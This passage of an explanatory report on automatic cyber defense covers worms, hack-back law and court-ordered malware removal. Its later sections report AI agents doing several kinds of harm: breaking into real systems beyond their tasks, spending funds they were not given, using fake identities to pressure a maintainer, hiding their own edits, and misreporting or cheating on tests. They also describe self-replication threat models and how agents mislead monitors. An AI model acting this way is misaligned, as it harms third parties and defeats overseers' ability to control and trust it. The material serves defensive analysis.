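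Waiting to install a patch is also becoming more dangerous. A patch reveals which part of a program was faulty, and Google reported in November that criminals use language models to work backward from patches to the flaws they fix. The trade-off is the same as for staged antivirus updates, but the delay can last weeks instead of hours. For an office laptop connected to the internet, an attack in that time may well be more likely than a faulty patch. Testing may still be worth the risk for a system that controls air traffic, because an outage there could do much more harm than a typical break-in.

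### Striking back at another computer

All of these responses act on the defender's own systems. In August 2014 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor who had leaked many of the agency's documents, told *Wired* about a program called MonsterMind that would go further. He said it would search internet traffic for signs of a foreign cyberattack, block the attack and then strike back with no human involvement. The NSA declined to comment, and it is not publicly known whether the program ever operated.

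Snowden's main objection was that attackers can disguise where an attack comes from. Someone in China could make an attack seem to come from Russia, and the American system might then hit a Russian hospital. Snowden also objected that the software would have to monitor all traffic entering the United States, including private communications.

The objection that attackers can disguise their origins applies much more to counterattacks than to blocking. Phalanx can shoot down a missile without knowing who fired it, and a network can drop a hostile packet without knowing who sent it. But the defender has to identify the sender to strike back. Even a genuine address may lead to the wrong person, since attackers often work through hijacked machines. Most people whose routers or televisions belong to a botnet probably don't know it, so automatic retaliation would harm other victims of the same attacker.

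Striking back is also generally illegal for private companies. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act criminalizes entering someone else's computer without authorization and has no exception for victims pursuing an attacker. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has a similar effect. A bill introduced in Congress in 2017 and again in 2019 would have let companies enter an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or disrupt the attack, provided they notified the FBI first, but it did not pass. Ko, who strongly favors automatic defense, also distinguishes software that repairs its owner's systems from software that hacks back.

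Governments have more freedom, but some still require approval for each operation. A law that Japan passed in May 2025 allows the police and military to enter and disable servers used in serious attacks. They normally need an independent commission's approval first, but the law allows exceptions when there is no time to ask.

### Removing malware with a court's permission

Police sometimes remove malware from computers whose owners don't know they are infected. In January 2021 police from several countries took control of the servers behind Emotet, malware that criminals used to install other malware. Infected computers regularly contacted these servers for instructions, so German police used the servers to send the computers a replacement file. The file cut their connection to the criminals and uninstalled Emotet on April 25. According to US prosecutors, more than 45,000 of the infected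 computers were in the United States.

Judges approved the FBI's removal of PlugX, malware that a group working for the Chinese government had used to spy on its victims. French police and the security company Sekoia had found a way to send infected computers a command that made PlugX delete itself. The FBI tested the command to make sure it did not affect legitimate files or collect information from the computers. In August 2024, it obtained the first of nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania. By the time the last one expired in January 2025, the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,250 computers in the United States. It notified the owners through their internet providers.

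The warrants replaced the owners' consent, which the FBI could not easily have obtained from thousands of people it had not yet identified. Since 2016, US court rules have allowed one judge to authorize remote searches of hacked computers in many parts of the country. The judge does not examine each computer, so the warrant is a form of standing authorization. But its criteria are unusually narrow, covering one kind of malware, one tested command and a fixed period.

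Such operations are slow. After seizing Emotet's servers, police waited three months to uninstall the malware, and the PlugX warrants covered more than four months. The delay did limited harm because the police already controlled the servers that could send the malware new instructions. A similar delay would be far too long when trying to stop malware that was still spreading or an intruder about to encrypt a hospital's records.

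## Computer worms: a fast threat that automatic defense mostly failed to contain

Worms copy themselves from machine to machine, often without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. They are the closest historical case to an AI system that spreads by itself, and the fastest of them left no time for a person to respond. Nobody built an automatic quarantine for worms across the internet, though one would probably have existed since about 2003 if a threat's speed were enough to make people accept automatic defense.

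### Slammer

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on January 25, 2003. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, SQL Server. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about six months earlier.

In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore, Paxson and colleagues measured the outbreak by recording packets sent to several blocks of addresses, including an unused block at the University of Wisconsin. Slammer chose its targets at random, so they could estimate its total traffic from the packets reaching these blocks. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines. The researchers counted 74,856 infected addresses, but the real total was higher because a programming error kept some copies of the worm from ever probing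 the monitored addresses.

A standard model of epidemics describes this growth. If *i* is the infected share of the vulnerable machines, and *β* is the number of new victims that one infected machine finds per second at the start, then

d*i*/d*t* = *βi*(1 − *i*).

While *i* is small, growth is exponential. It slows later because more probes reach machines that already have the worm. A doubling time of 8.5 seconds means that *β* is about 0.08 per second, so early in the outbreak each infected machine infects another about every 12 seconds. Starting from one infected machine out of 75,000, the worm would infect half of them in 2 minutes and 18 seconds, and 90% of them 27 seconds after that. The real outbreak took longer because after about three minutes the worm's own traffic had filled many of the connections it needed to spread.

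The number of machines infected by Code Red, a worm that spread in 2001, doubled only every 37 minutes because the worm had to open a TCP connection to each target and wait for an answer. Slammer fitted into a single UDP packet of 404 bytes, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed, averaging about 4,000 a second.

Slammer contained no destructive code, but its traffic cut off whole sites, and airlines canceled flights. The same researchers' *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003) also mentions that cash machines failed, as did data-entry terminals at an emergency call center near Seattle.

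Within an hour, many network operators were dropping all UDP packets addressed to port 1434, which Slammer used. Hardly any important traffic used that port, so the filter did little harm. It relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because nearly every vulnerable machine was already infected. Moore and colleagues concluded that defenses against worms had to be automatic. They added that if Slammer had stopped transmitting after ten minutes, defenders might have needed hours or days just to identify the attack.

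### How fast a quarantine would have to be

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated defenses against a worm like Code Red. They assumed 360,000 vulnerable machines, with each infected one probing ten random addresses a second. By chance, some worms spread faster than average early on, so the researchers ran each simulation at least 100 times and judged a defense by the infection level that 95% of runs did not exceed. They called a defense completely effective if it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours.

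They compared address blocking, in which machines drop all packets from addresses that the system has identified as infected, with content filtering, in which machines drop any packet that matches the worm's signature. If every machine on the internet took part, address blocking worked as long as the system reacted within 20 minutes, and content filtering worked as long as it reacted within two hours.

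Address blocking has less time than content filtering because it must detect each infected machine separately and block it before it finds its next victim. A machine that probes ten of the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses each second finds one of the 360,000 vulnerable machines about every 20 minutes. With content filtering, a signature from the first infected machine stops all the others, and the system only has to act before the worm reaches 1% of its potential victims.

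The same reasoning gives much shorter limits for Slammer. Address blocking would have had to react within about 12 seconds. Content filtering would have had about 80 seconds, by which time an average outbreak would have reached 750 machines.

Universal participation was never realistic, so the researchers also simulated partial coverage with a two-hour reaction time. When three quarters of customer networks, such as those of companies and universities, filtered traffic at their borders, the worm still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filtering by internet providers worked much better because they also carry other networks' traffic. When the 40 largest providers filtered all the traffic they carried, the worm infected fewer than 5% of the vulnerable machines.

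Even the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18% against a worm ten times as fast, however quickly they reacted. The worm kept spreading along the small share of paths between machines that avoided all of those providers.

A worm could spread even faster if its author listed vulnerable machines beforehand. Staniford, Moore and colleagues (2004), in *The Top Speed of Flash Worms*, simulated one that reached 95% of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. No network-wide system could detect such a worm, write a signature and distribute it in half a second, so beyond a certain speed automatic reaction also fails, and only machines that are already protected are safe.

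### Slowing the infected machine

Matthew Williamson, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, proposed putting that protection on the machine that might spread the worm. He observed in *Throttling Viruses* that an infected machine tries to contact as many different machines as possible, while a healthy one makes fewer connections, mostly to machines it has contacted recently.

*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a program built on this principle. The program keeps a list of the last five addresses the machine has connected to and lets new connections to them through immediately. A connection to any other address may have to wait in a queue, from which the program releases one address per second. A web page that loads material from eight unfamiliar servers would take a few extra seconds to finish loading. If the queue reaches 100 connection attempts,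 the program treats this as a sign of a worm and blocks all further attempts.

This stopped Nimda, a worm from 2001, after a quarter of a second, and a version for UDP stopped Slammer after 0.02 seconds. At the average rates in the same tests, a queue of 100 would take several times longer to fill, so the worms may have sent their probes in bursts. A worm making 20 attempts a second triggered the block after 5.4 seconds, and five of its connections got out before then.

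There is less evidence that ordinary users would hardly notice the throttle. Colleagues who installed it reported no problems, and in a simulation using recorded traffic from Hewlett-Packard's network, most packets passed without delay and the program flagged no legitimate traffic as a worm. Twycross and Williamson called these results preliminary. Their subjects were office users at one company, whereas a mail server or a file-sharing program contacts unfamiliar machines all day. Microsoft added a related limit to Windows XP in 2004, allowing only ten unfinished connection attempts at once. Users of file-sharing programs shared modified system files to remove it, and later versions of Windows dropped it.

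The throttle also needs wide adoption. On a test network of 16 machines, Nimda infected all of them in just over 20 minutes when none had the throttle. Installing it on half of them did not slow the worm. When three quarters had it, the worm infected about half the machines in the same time. The throttle does not keep worms out of the machine it runs on, so until adoption is that wide, an owner who installs it mainly spares other people some traffic.

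A worm's author could also keep it under the limit by having it probe only one new address a second. In the simulated Code Red outbreak, the number of infected machines would still double about every 2.3 hours, but the worm would need nearly two days to infect most of its victims. That delay would give people valuable time to respond.

### Welchia, a worm that removed another worm

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched in mid-July. About a week later someone released Welchia, a worm that broke into computers through the same flaw, then automatically removed Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch without the owners' agreement.

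Welchia searched for new machines so aggressively that it overloaded networks. Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003) reports that many people lost email and internet access on the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, which the US Navy was building for nearly 400,000 users. Blaster had not affected any computer on that network. On August 21 about 5,000 computers still had problems, and technicians had to visit some remote sites. The network's staff director said they could have shut down the whole network to fix it, but did not want to.

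The same official called Welchia "an unintentional denial-of-service attack" in Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003). The Department of Veterans Affairs also coped well with Blaster but then struggled with Welchia, which was supposed to remove Blaster. The Internal Revenue Service was already using automated tools to test and install the patch but had not finished when Welchia arrived.

Whoever wrote Welchia could not test it on the networks it would enter or recall it once it was released. Its traffic also reached people whose computers needed no repair. The FBI, by contrast, later removed PlugX with a tested command and a judge's approval.

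### WannaCry and the accidental kill switch

On May 12, 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted files on more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries and demanded payment, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, the British government's auditor. The worm affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run England's hospitals and other health services. It locked staff at 34 of them out of their devices. The other 46 reported disruption, although the health service did not class them as infected. Some of these 46 had shut down email and other systems as a precaution because central advice came too late, and their staff went back to pen and paper. The health service estimated that hospitals canceled more than 19,000 appointments.

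Researcher Marcus Hutchins stopped the worm by accident, as he explains in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). About five and a half hours after the outbreak began, he came home from lunch, ran a copy of the worm on an isolated machine and saw it look up an unregistered web domain. He registered the domain, as he had done with several thousand others in the previous year, because infected machines that contact such a domain reveal how far the malware has spread.

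WannaCry was written to exit if the domain answered. Hutchins thinks the check was a clumsy defense against researchers, whose test systems often answer requests for any domain, even one that does not exist. Once he registered the domain, every new copy of the worm exited as if it were running on a test system. A colleague first told Hutchins, wrongly, that registering the domain had set off the encryption, and he learned only that evening that it had made the worm exit.

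An automatic defense could have undone this. If a company's filter had blocked the new domain as suspicious, the worm would have received no answer and encrypted the company's files. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped keep others from mistaking Hutchins's servers for the criminals'.

Hutchins warned that an attacker only had to remove the check and start again. Two days later, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a new version with a different domain, which the company also registered. Defenders cannot count on such luck, and the first registration came too late for the hospitals that the worm had hit that morning.

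### Package worms from 2025 onward

More recent worms spread through software packages, which are pieces of code that programmers share and reuse. JavaScript programmers mostly get them from npm, a registry owned by GitHub. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud began to spread there. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys and published them online. If it found a key to the programmer's npm account, it used it to release infected versions of the programmer's packages, which other programmers then installed.

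By September 16 the worm had infected at least 187 packages, including several from CrowdStrike, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Decipher's *GitHub aims to improve npm security after malware campaigns* (2025) reported that GitHub announced on September 22 that it had removed more than 500 packages and was blocking uploads that contained known traces of the worm. The next day the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued an alert, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), which advised developers to use phishing-resistant logins and block connections to a website linked to the attack.

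GitHub's upload block is a form of content filtering. Every package on npm passes through one company's servers, so the block did not need the cooperation of 40 internet providers. The announcement still came about a week after the first reports, although GitHub probably removed many packages sooner.

Worms of this kind kept returning in 2026. In August, one called ChainDrop produced 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages, according to the Russian-language *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026). TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* puts the number of packages at more than 1,300, based on research by the security company Aikido. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the infected packages together had more than two billion installations a month. That figure includes installations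 of harmless versions, so the number of computers that received the worm will be much lower.

ChainDrop began when attackers took over the automated release process of keyv, a popular npm package. They published the first malicious version through npm's "Trusted Publishers" mechanism, so it arrived through a genuine channel, much like a phishing email from a hijacked company account. The worm received its commands through the public Ethereum blockchain, which leaves defenders no single domain or server to seize. It is unclear how long npm took to remove every infected release.

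Signature filtering has not been reliable even against old versions of worms. In September 2026, four package releases containing a known form of Shai-Hulud got past npm's malware scanning, and Aikido found them (Woollacott, 2026, *Is Shai-Hulud back?*). Later that month, a worm hit npm and PyPI, the main Python registry, at the same time. It activated when someone ran the infected code rather than during installation (Antipov, 2026, *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*), so a check that looks only at installation behavior would miss it. By October, Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, described worms that infect hundreds of packages within hours as ordinary.

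These worms are slower than Slammer but harder to tell from normal activity. They use valid keys and ordinary websites. A programmer's infected computer may contact no more unfamiliar machines than usual, so Williamson's throttle would probably not detect them.

### Why nobody built an internet-wide quarantine

The providers best placed to stop a worm would have gained little from doing so. A provider that filters passing traffic mostly protects other companies' customers, but it pays for the equipment and gets the complaints when the filter is wrong. To react within minutes, dozens of competing companies in different countries would also have had to let their routers filter traffic using signatures written by someone else's software. Few would have had reason to trust such a system in 2003, and the CenturyLink outage of 2020 showed how much damage a single bad rule can do inside one provider's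 network.

Blocking a worm could also harm bystanders. Slammer used a port that few people needed, but Moore and colleagues warned that if a worm used the ports for web pages or domain names, blocking them could do more harm than the worm itself. Filtering by a precise signature would avoid this, but only if software could write a correct one within minutes, for a program no analyst had studied. An attacker might also release a fake worm containing a piece of some company's legitimate traffic, so that the quarantine blocked the company.

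Real outbreaks are also so rare that, as with break-ins, even a very good detector would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one real outbreak occurs each year, and a system decides once a minute, or 525,600 times a year, whether a new worm is spreading. If it is wrong in one of every 100,000 harmless minutes, it will falsely quarantine much of the internet about five times for each real outbreak.

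Cutting off individual infected computers would affect fewer people, and in 2010 Scott Charney of Microsoft proposed that internet providers do this. Schneier on Security's *Internet Quarantines* (2010) notes that some private networks already admitted only computers that had current patches and passed an antivirus check. The owner of a private network can set such conditions for everyone on it, but a household that loses its internet connection may also lose its phone service and someone's ability to work from home, and may not know how to remove the worm.

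Meanwhile, prevention improved. From 2004, Windows XP came with its firewall switched on, which blocked most connections that the user had not started. Home routers had much the same effect, and automatic updates closed many of the flaws that worms exploited. In the epidemic model, having fewer vulnerable machines also slows a worm, because its probes hit a victim less often. If nine in ten of the machines that Slammer infected had been patched, the worm would have doubled every 85 seconds instead of every 8.5, and would have taken more than 20 minutes to reach 90% of the remaining 7,500.

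Fast worms that scan the whole internet became rarer, probably in large part because of prevention, though criminals also learned to prefer infections that owners do not notice. Prevention was never complete. Conficker infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008, and every health organization that WannaCry infected was running an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows. The National Audit Office found that properly managed firewalls would have protected even organizations that had not patched. In March and April, the health service's digital agency had warned organizations to patch, but it had no power to make them do so.

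Slammer, Blaster and WannaCry all exploited flaws for which a patch had been available for between four weeks and six months. A worm that exploited an unknown flaw in a program whose traffic firewalls have to let through, such as a web server, would get past both patching and firewalls. Existing automatic containment, such as Microsoft's isolation of suspect devices, works only inside networks whose owners have installed it.

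## What a rogue AI might do, and which conditions each threat meets

A rogue AI could spread by itself as worms do, flood a target with traffic, break into systems, copy itself to outside computers and pay for them, misuse access that someone has given it, or do gradual damage through deception and subtly bad work. These threats differ in how well they meet the seven conditions that might explain why people accepted automatic defense: speed, volume, recognizability, local effect, reversibility, feedback and settled liability.

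No publicly known AI system has clearly met the full definition of a rogue AI, which requires both pursuing unauthorized goals of its own and resisting or escaping control. The closest evidence concerns AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through tasks on their own. In 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that agents had acted against outside systems or people without permission. By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). In the cases with published details, the agents were mostly still trying to finish tasks people had given them.

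### Flooding a target with traffic

There seems to be no documented case of an AI system launching a DDoS attack on its own initiative, so this threat is a projection. Existing defenses would work against it with little change, because flood filters drop packets based on their contents and volume, regardless of who sent them. Like human attackers, a rogue AI would need a large number of machines, which it could hijack or rent from criminals who run botnets.

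An AI might adapt better than most attackers. Cloudflare's filter looks for header values that many attack packets share, so an attacker who noticed which packets were getting through could keep changing those values. If the defense takes three seconds to write and spread a new rule, and the attacker changes the packets every ten seconds, about 30% of the flood gets through. If the attacker changes them every three seconds, nearly all of it gets through, and the defender has to use a broader rule that also blocks legitimate users. These changes would be too fast for a person on either side to keep up with, which strengthens the case that the threat meets the speed condition, but they also make the attack harder to recognize.

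Floods of web requests would be harder to filter. An AI that controlled real browsers could load pages, pause and click much as people do, and AI crawlers are already hard for filters to distinguish from attackers. An agent could also overload a site by accident while collecting data, as the Welchia worm overloaded networks while repairing computers.

### Breaking into systems

AI systems have already done most of the work in real break-ins, although people chose the targets. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

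The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defenses. Their software divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and each job looked legitimate on its own. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and certificates, and tried these on other systems in the same network. At one technology company, it copied account details from a database, created a hidden account for later use, and sorted the stolen data by its value to spies.

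Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People approved the move from scanning to attacking, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and its operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Extracting a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. Leaving people out would therefore have saved little working time, though it would have removed any wait for an operator to return.

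Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or reported passwords that did not work, which slowed the group down. At its busiest, the campaign made several requests a second, which showed that software was doing the work, and the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. But Anthropic could see the whole campaign because every request passed through its servers, while each victim could see only what reached its own network. If a rogue AI ran on computers that its developer did not control, nobody would be able to see the whole campaign in this way.

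Other agents have broken into systems they weren't told to attack. Anthropic found four such incidents, across seven test runs, in its records. In each, the model was asked to retrieve a piece of secret data from a simulated network and told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organizations' accounts and stopped after identifying them as real. When Anthropic reran that case from earlier points, the model usually continued.

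OpenAI's worst case was an intrusion into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes it mainly to a research model that the company had never released, and says models resorted to such methods to solve hard tasks. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment. He distinguished this from Anthropic's tests, which the company had connected to the internet by mistake. The OpenAI case is therefore the closest of these to an escape.

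On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian government agency and turned to another. It broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent found it could send commands to the server through the public reporting page without a password. It read program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

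OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. It emailed the Australian agency's address for tips from the public on September 10, 83 days after the breach. Agency staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on September 15.

Most of these break-ins took hours, so a person would have time to approve a response if someone raised the alarm early. Deleting or encrypting the data at the end can take seconds, so speed is sometimes a reason to automate. The volume of attacks is a more consistent reason, since a single group attacked about 30 organizations at once. The defender can isolate its own computers and reconnect them later, and employees who lose their connection will soon complain. Defenders can recognize a scan of a whole network fairly easily, but they have more trouble recognizing a login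 with a stolen password.

### Copying itself to other computers and paying for them

The best-known analysis of this threat is *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. An AI first has to obtain a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It then has to earn money, perhaps through email scams, and rent or buy processors without revealing that it is an AI. It also has to keep enough copies running to survive when the authorities find some of them. METR found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents.

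Nobody has reported an AI doing all of this outside a test, but some of the steps have appeared separately. In the most serious of the four incidents that Anthropic studied, Claude Mythos 5 was trying to publish a package on PyPI, the Python registry. Registering required an email address, and getting one required a phone number. To buy a number, it tried to use other people's credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free, disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked.

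The model then published three versions of a malicious package, and 15 real systems installed it. One of those systems leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. The model did not try to copy itself, and Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the exercise. But it got past an identity check, which had been difficult for earlier models.

That difficulty appeared in RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's April 2025 set of tests for the skills an AI needs to copy itself. Models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running for long. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of 20 kinds of task. That model is now several generations old, so the results probably understate what current models can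 do.

A population of paying copies would grow at a rate that depends on money. Let *e* be what one copy earns in a day after paying for its own processors, *k* the cost of setting up another copy, and *s* the share of copies that defenders shut down each day. The population grows when

*e* / *k* > *s*.

Suppose a copy of a rogue AI rents eight processors at $3 an hour each, so it must earn $576 a day to keep running. If it earns $626 and a new copy costs $1,000 to set up, the $50 surplus allows growth of 5% a day (*e* / *k*). Without interference, the number of copies would double about every two weeks, and investigators would have to find each copy within 20 days on average to stop the growth. These figures are invented, and an AI that stole its computing power could grow faster. But even at ten times the rate, investigators would have about two days to find each copy, whereas the Slammer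 worm doubled in seconds.

Size also slows an AI down. The Slammer worm fitted into 404 bytes. A model whose weights take up one terabyte is about 2.5 billion times bigger, and few of the computers it might break into could run it. An AI could avoid this by leaving the weights where they are and spreading only a small program that sends requests to the model through stolen accounts. Such a program could spread as quickly as an ordinary worm, but the company running the model could disable every copy by closing the stolen accounts, provided it could identify them.

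Speed is therefore a weak reason to automate the response to self-copying, except when the weights are leaving the developer's computers. Volume is also low at first. Local effect is the larger problem. A developer can block a transfer out of its own network, and a cloud company can suspend a customer's machine under its contract, but neither can act against copies on a third company's hardware, which may be in a country whose authorities refuse to help.

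Customer complaints would also become a less reliable sign of error. When a cloud company suspends a customer by mistake, the customer complains and the company can correct the error. A rogue AI posing as a small business could complain just as convincingly, and it would have a strong reason to do so.

### Misusing access it was given

An agent can do harm without breaking into anything if someone has already given it the access it needs. UK AISI's tests in July 2026 are a partial example, because the institute had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models attempted security exercises on two simulated networks in 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organizations outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, the number that Anthropic's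 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also left messages on GitHub inviting other agents in the same exercise to cooperate, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

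A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But it concluded that in several cases the outcome depended on people being careful, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

Nearly every step in this attack was something programmers routinely do, such as opening accounts, proposing changes, commenting on other people's proposals and editing their own comments. The actions were hostile because of the code's purpose and because one agent was using several names, and neither is visible in a single request to GitHub's servers.

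OpenAI has published similar cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that found a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not provided and used it to pay for something to finish a task. In its written reasoning, the model questioned whether it had permission, then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Another model accessed and changed internal systems while doing research for a dashboard. OpenAI had listed 19 incidents by mid-October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI often learned of them months later.

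*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports discouraging results for defenders who hope to screen agents by asking them what they are doing. The researchers worked from the record of the July attack. When an agent's record of its work grows too long, software replaces it with a summary. The researchers edited this summary so that the model would seem to have learned earlier that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The model then either continued with simulated tools that could not reach the internet or answered questions about the situation.

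With about four added facts, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. With 16 added facts, it still attacked in every run. With those facts and a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they acknowledged, when asked, that real people would suffer. A seventh model, Opus 5.5, did not attack, perhaps partly because it noticed more often that it might be in a test.

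Reading an agent's reasoning helps only somewhat more. Models that attacked wrote about harming real people in 11% to 57% of those runs, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was simulated, and gave poor reasons. One was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers' projects do too. Anthropic reported that in the PyPI case, the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled a new system being tested for reviewing such reasoning afterward. Another set of monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught that behavior.

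This threat is hard to recognize, but it meets most of the other conditions. Agents act too often for people to check each action, and some actions, such as deleting records, cause damage immediately. A company can pause its own agent or withdraw its password without touching anyone else's property. If the pause was a mistake, the person waiting for the work will notice, and restarting the agent is usually easy unless it stopped halfway through a delicate change. A missile is almost the opposite case, because radar can recognize it easily but nobody can take back a shot at the wrong target.

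### Slow harm through deception or bad work

An agent could also deliberately do its assigned job slightly badly. It might leave a security hole in one program out of hundreds, choose a test that makes a dangerous model look safe, or report a result it never obtained. Nobody has confirmed a long campaign of this kind, but there are several documented cases of shorter deceptions.

Forlini writes that on October 6, 2026, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. *OpenAI Reveals 6 AI Misalignment Incidents* (Abdullahi, 2026) covers six reports that OpenAI published in September, which describe, among other things, models that hid their mistakes. In one analysis by UK AISI, every model sometimes tried to cheat on security tests. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, so the institute thinks that training methods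 matter more than raw ability.

Training can reinforce such behavior. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, argues that when an automatic grader fails to notice cheating, it rewards the model and makes similar cheating more likely. One of OpenAI's graders failed in this way after a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The grader marked some of the resulting answers as correct.

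There is also evidence against the worst version of this threat. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models as coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The test may also miss sabotage that looks exactly like an honest mistake.

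How long sabotage could stay hidden depends on how often honest work goes wrong. Suppose 2% of an honest agent's code changes contain a security flaw, and a rogue agent raises this to 3%. If *p* is the normal rate and *d* the increase, reviewers need to examine about

*n* = 4*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

changes before the expected increase equals two standard errors, a common rough test for ruling out chance. Here that is 784 changes. By then the agent would have added about eight flaws more than an honest one, on top of about 16 ordinary ones, and reviewers would still not know which were deliberate. They would also have to find every flaw they looked for, and a good saboteur would choose flaws that reviewers tend to miss.

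Flaws that a rogue AI hides in code take weeks or months to cause harm, so speed is not a reason to automate the defense. The volume of code is a reason, because AI now writes more than people could review line by line. Rejecting a suspect change has only local effects and does little harm, and someone waiting for the work will ask what happened. However, it is hard to tell which changes are flawed, and software that rejected every change with some chance of a hidden flaw would reject nearly everything.

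### Ordinary actions and measurable traces

Most of these threats become hard to recognize once the agent has valid credentials. A server receives the same password whether the owner or a thief enters it, and an agent that already has permission does not need to steal one. Responding within a millisecond does not help until something identifies the agent as hostile.

Evidence that an agent is hostile might build up as it does in the spam filter that multiplies odds. If hostile and honest agents read a customer database equally often, reading it leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose instead that one agent in 100,000 is hostile, and that an agent does a series of slightly odd things, each twice as common among hostile agents as among honest ones. After ten such actions, the chance that this agent is hostile is still only about 1%. It passes 50% after 17 actions and 90% after 20.

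This assumes that the odd actions are independent. They rarely are, since one unusual but legitimate job can explain all of them. An agent could also do serious damage in fewer than 17 steps. But an agent that takes several actions a second would produce 20 pieces of evidence within seconds, so only software could add it up in time. The espionage campaign was detected in roughly this way, through sustained activity made up of individually plausible jobs.

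Some actions a rogue AI would need to take are much more conspicuous than a login. Theft of model weights is the best example, because the files are so large. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, one terabyte takes about 22 hours to send. If the computers that store the weights normally send out 10 gigabytes a day, and an alarm goes off at twice that amount, a thief would need about 100 days to send the terabyte without triggering it. This alarm only requires a count of the bytes sent, so it works even when the thief's intent is unknown.

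This works best if the developer keeps the weights on machines that have little reason to send data out. A thief could compress the files or divide them among many routes, and an agent with enough permissions might weaken the monitoring. It also does not protect a model whose developer has published the weights.

Mass scanning is also easy to see. An agent that contacts thousands of unfamiliar machines in a few minutes behaves like the worms that Williamson's throttle caught, even if it has a valid password. But an attacker with one valid password may not need to scan. A sudden jump in the use of computing power is visible too. If a cloud customer who normally spends $200 a month starts spending $576 a day on processors, the cloud provider can ask for confirmation or pause the new machines. An AI that paid its bills and grew gradually, however, would look like a successful startup.

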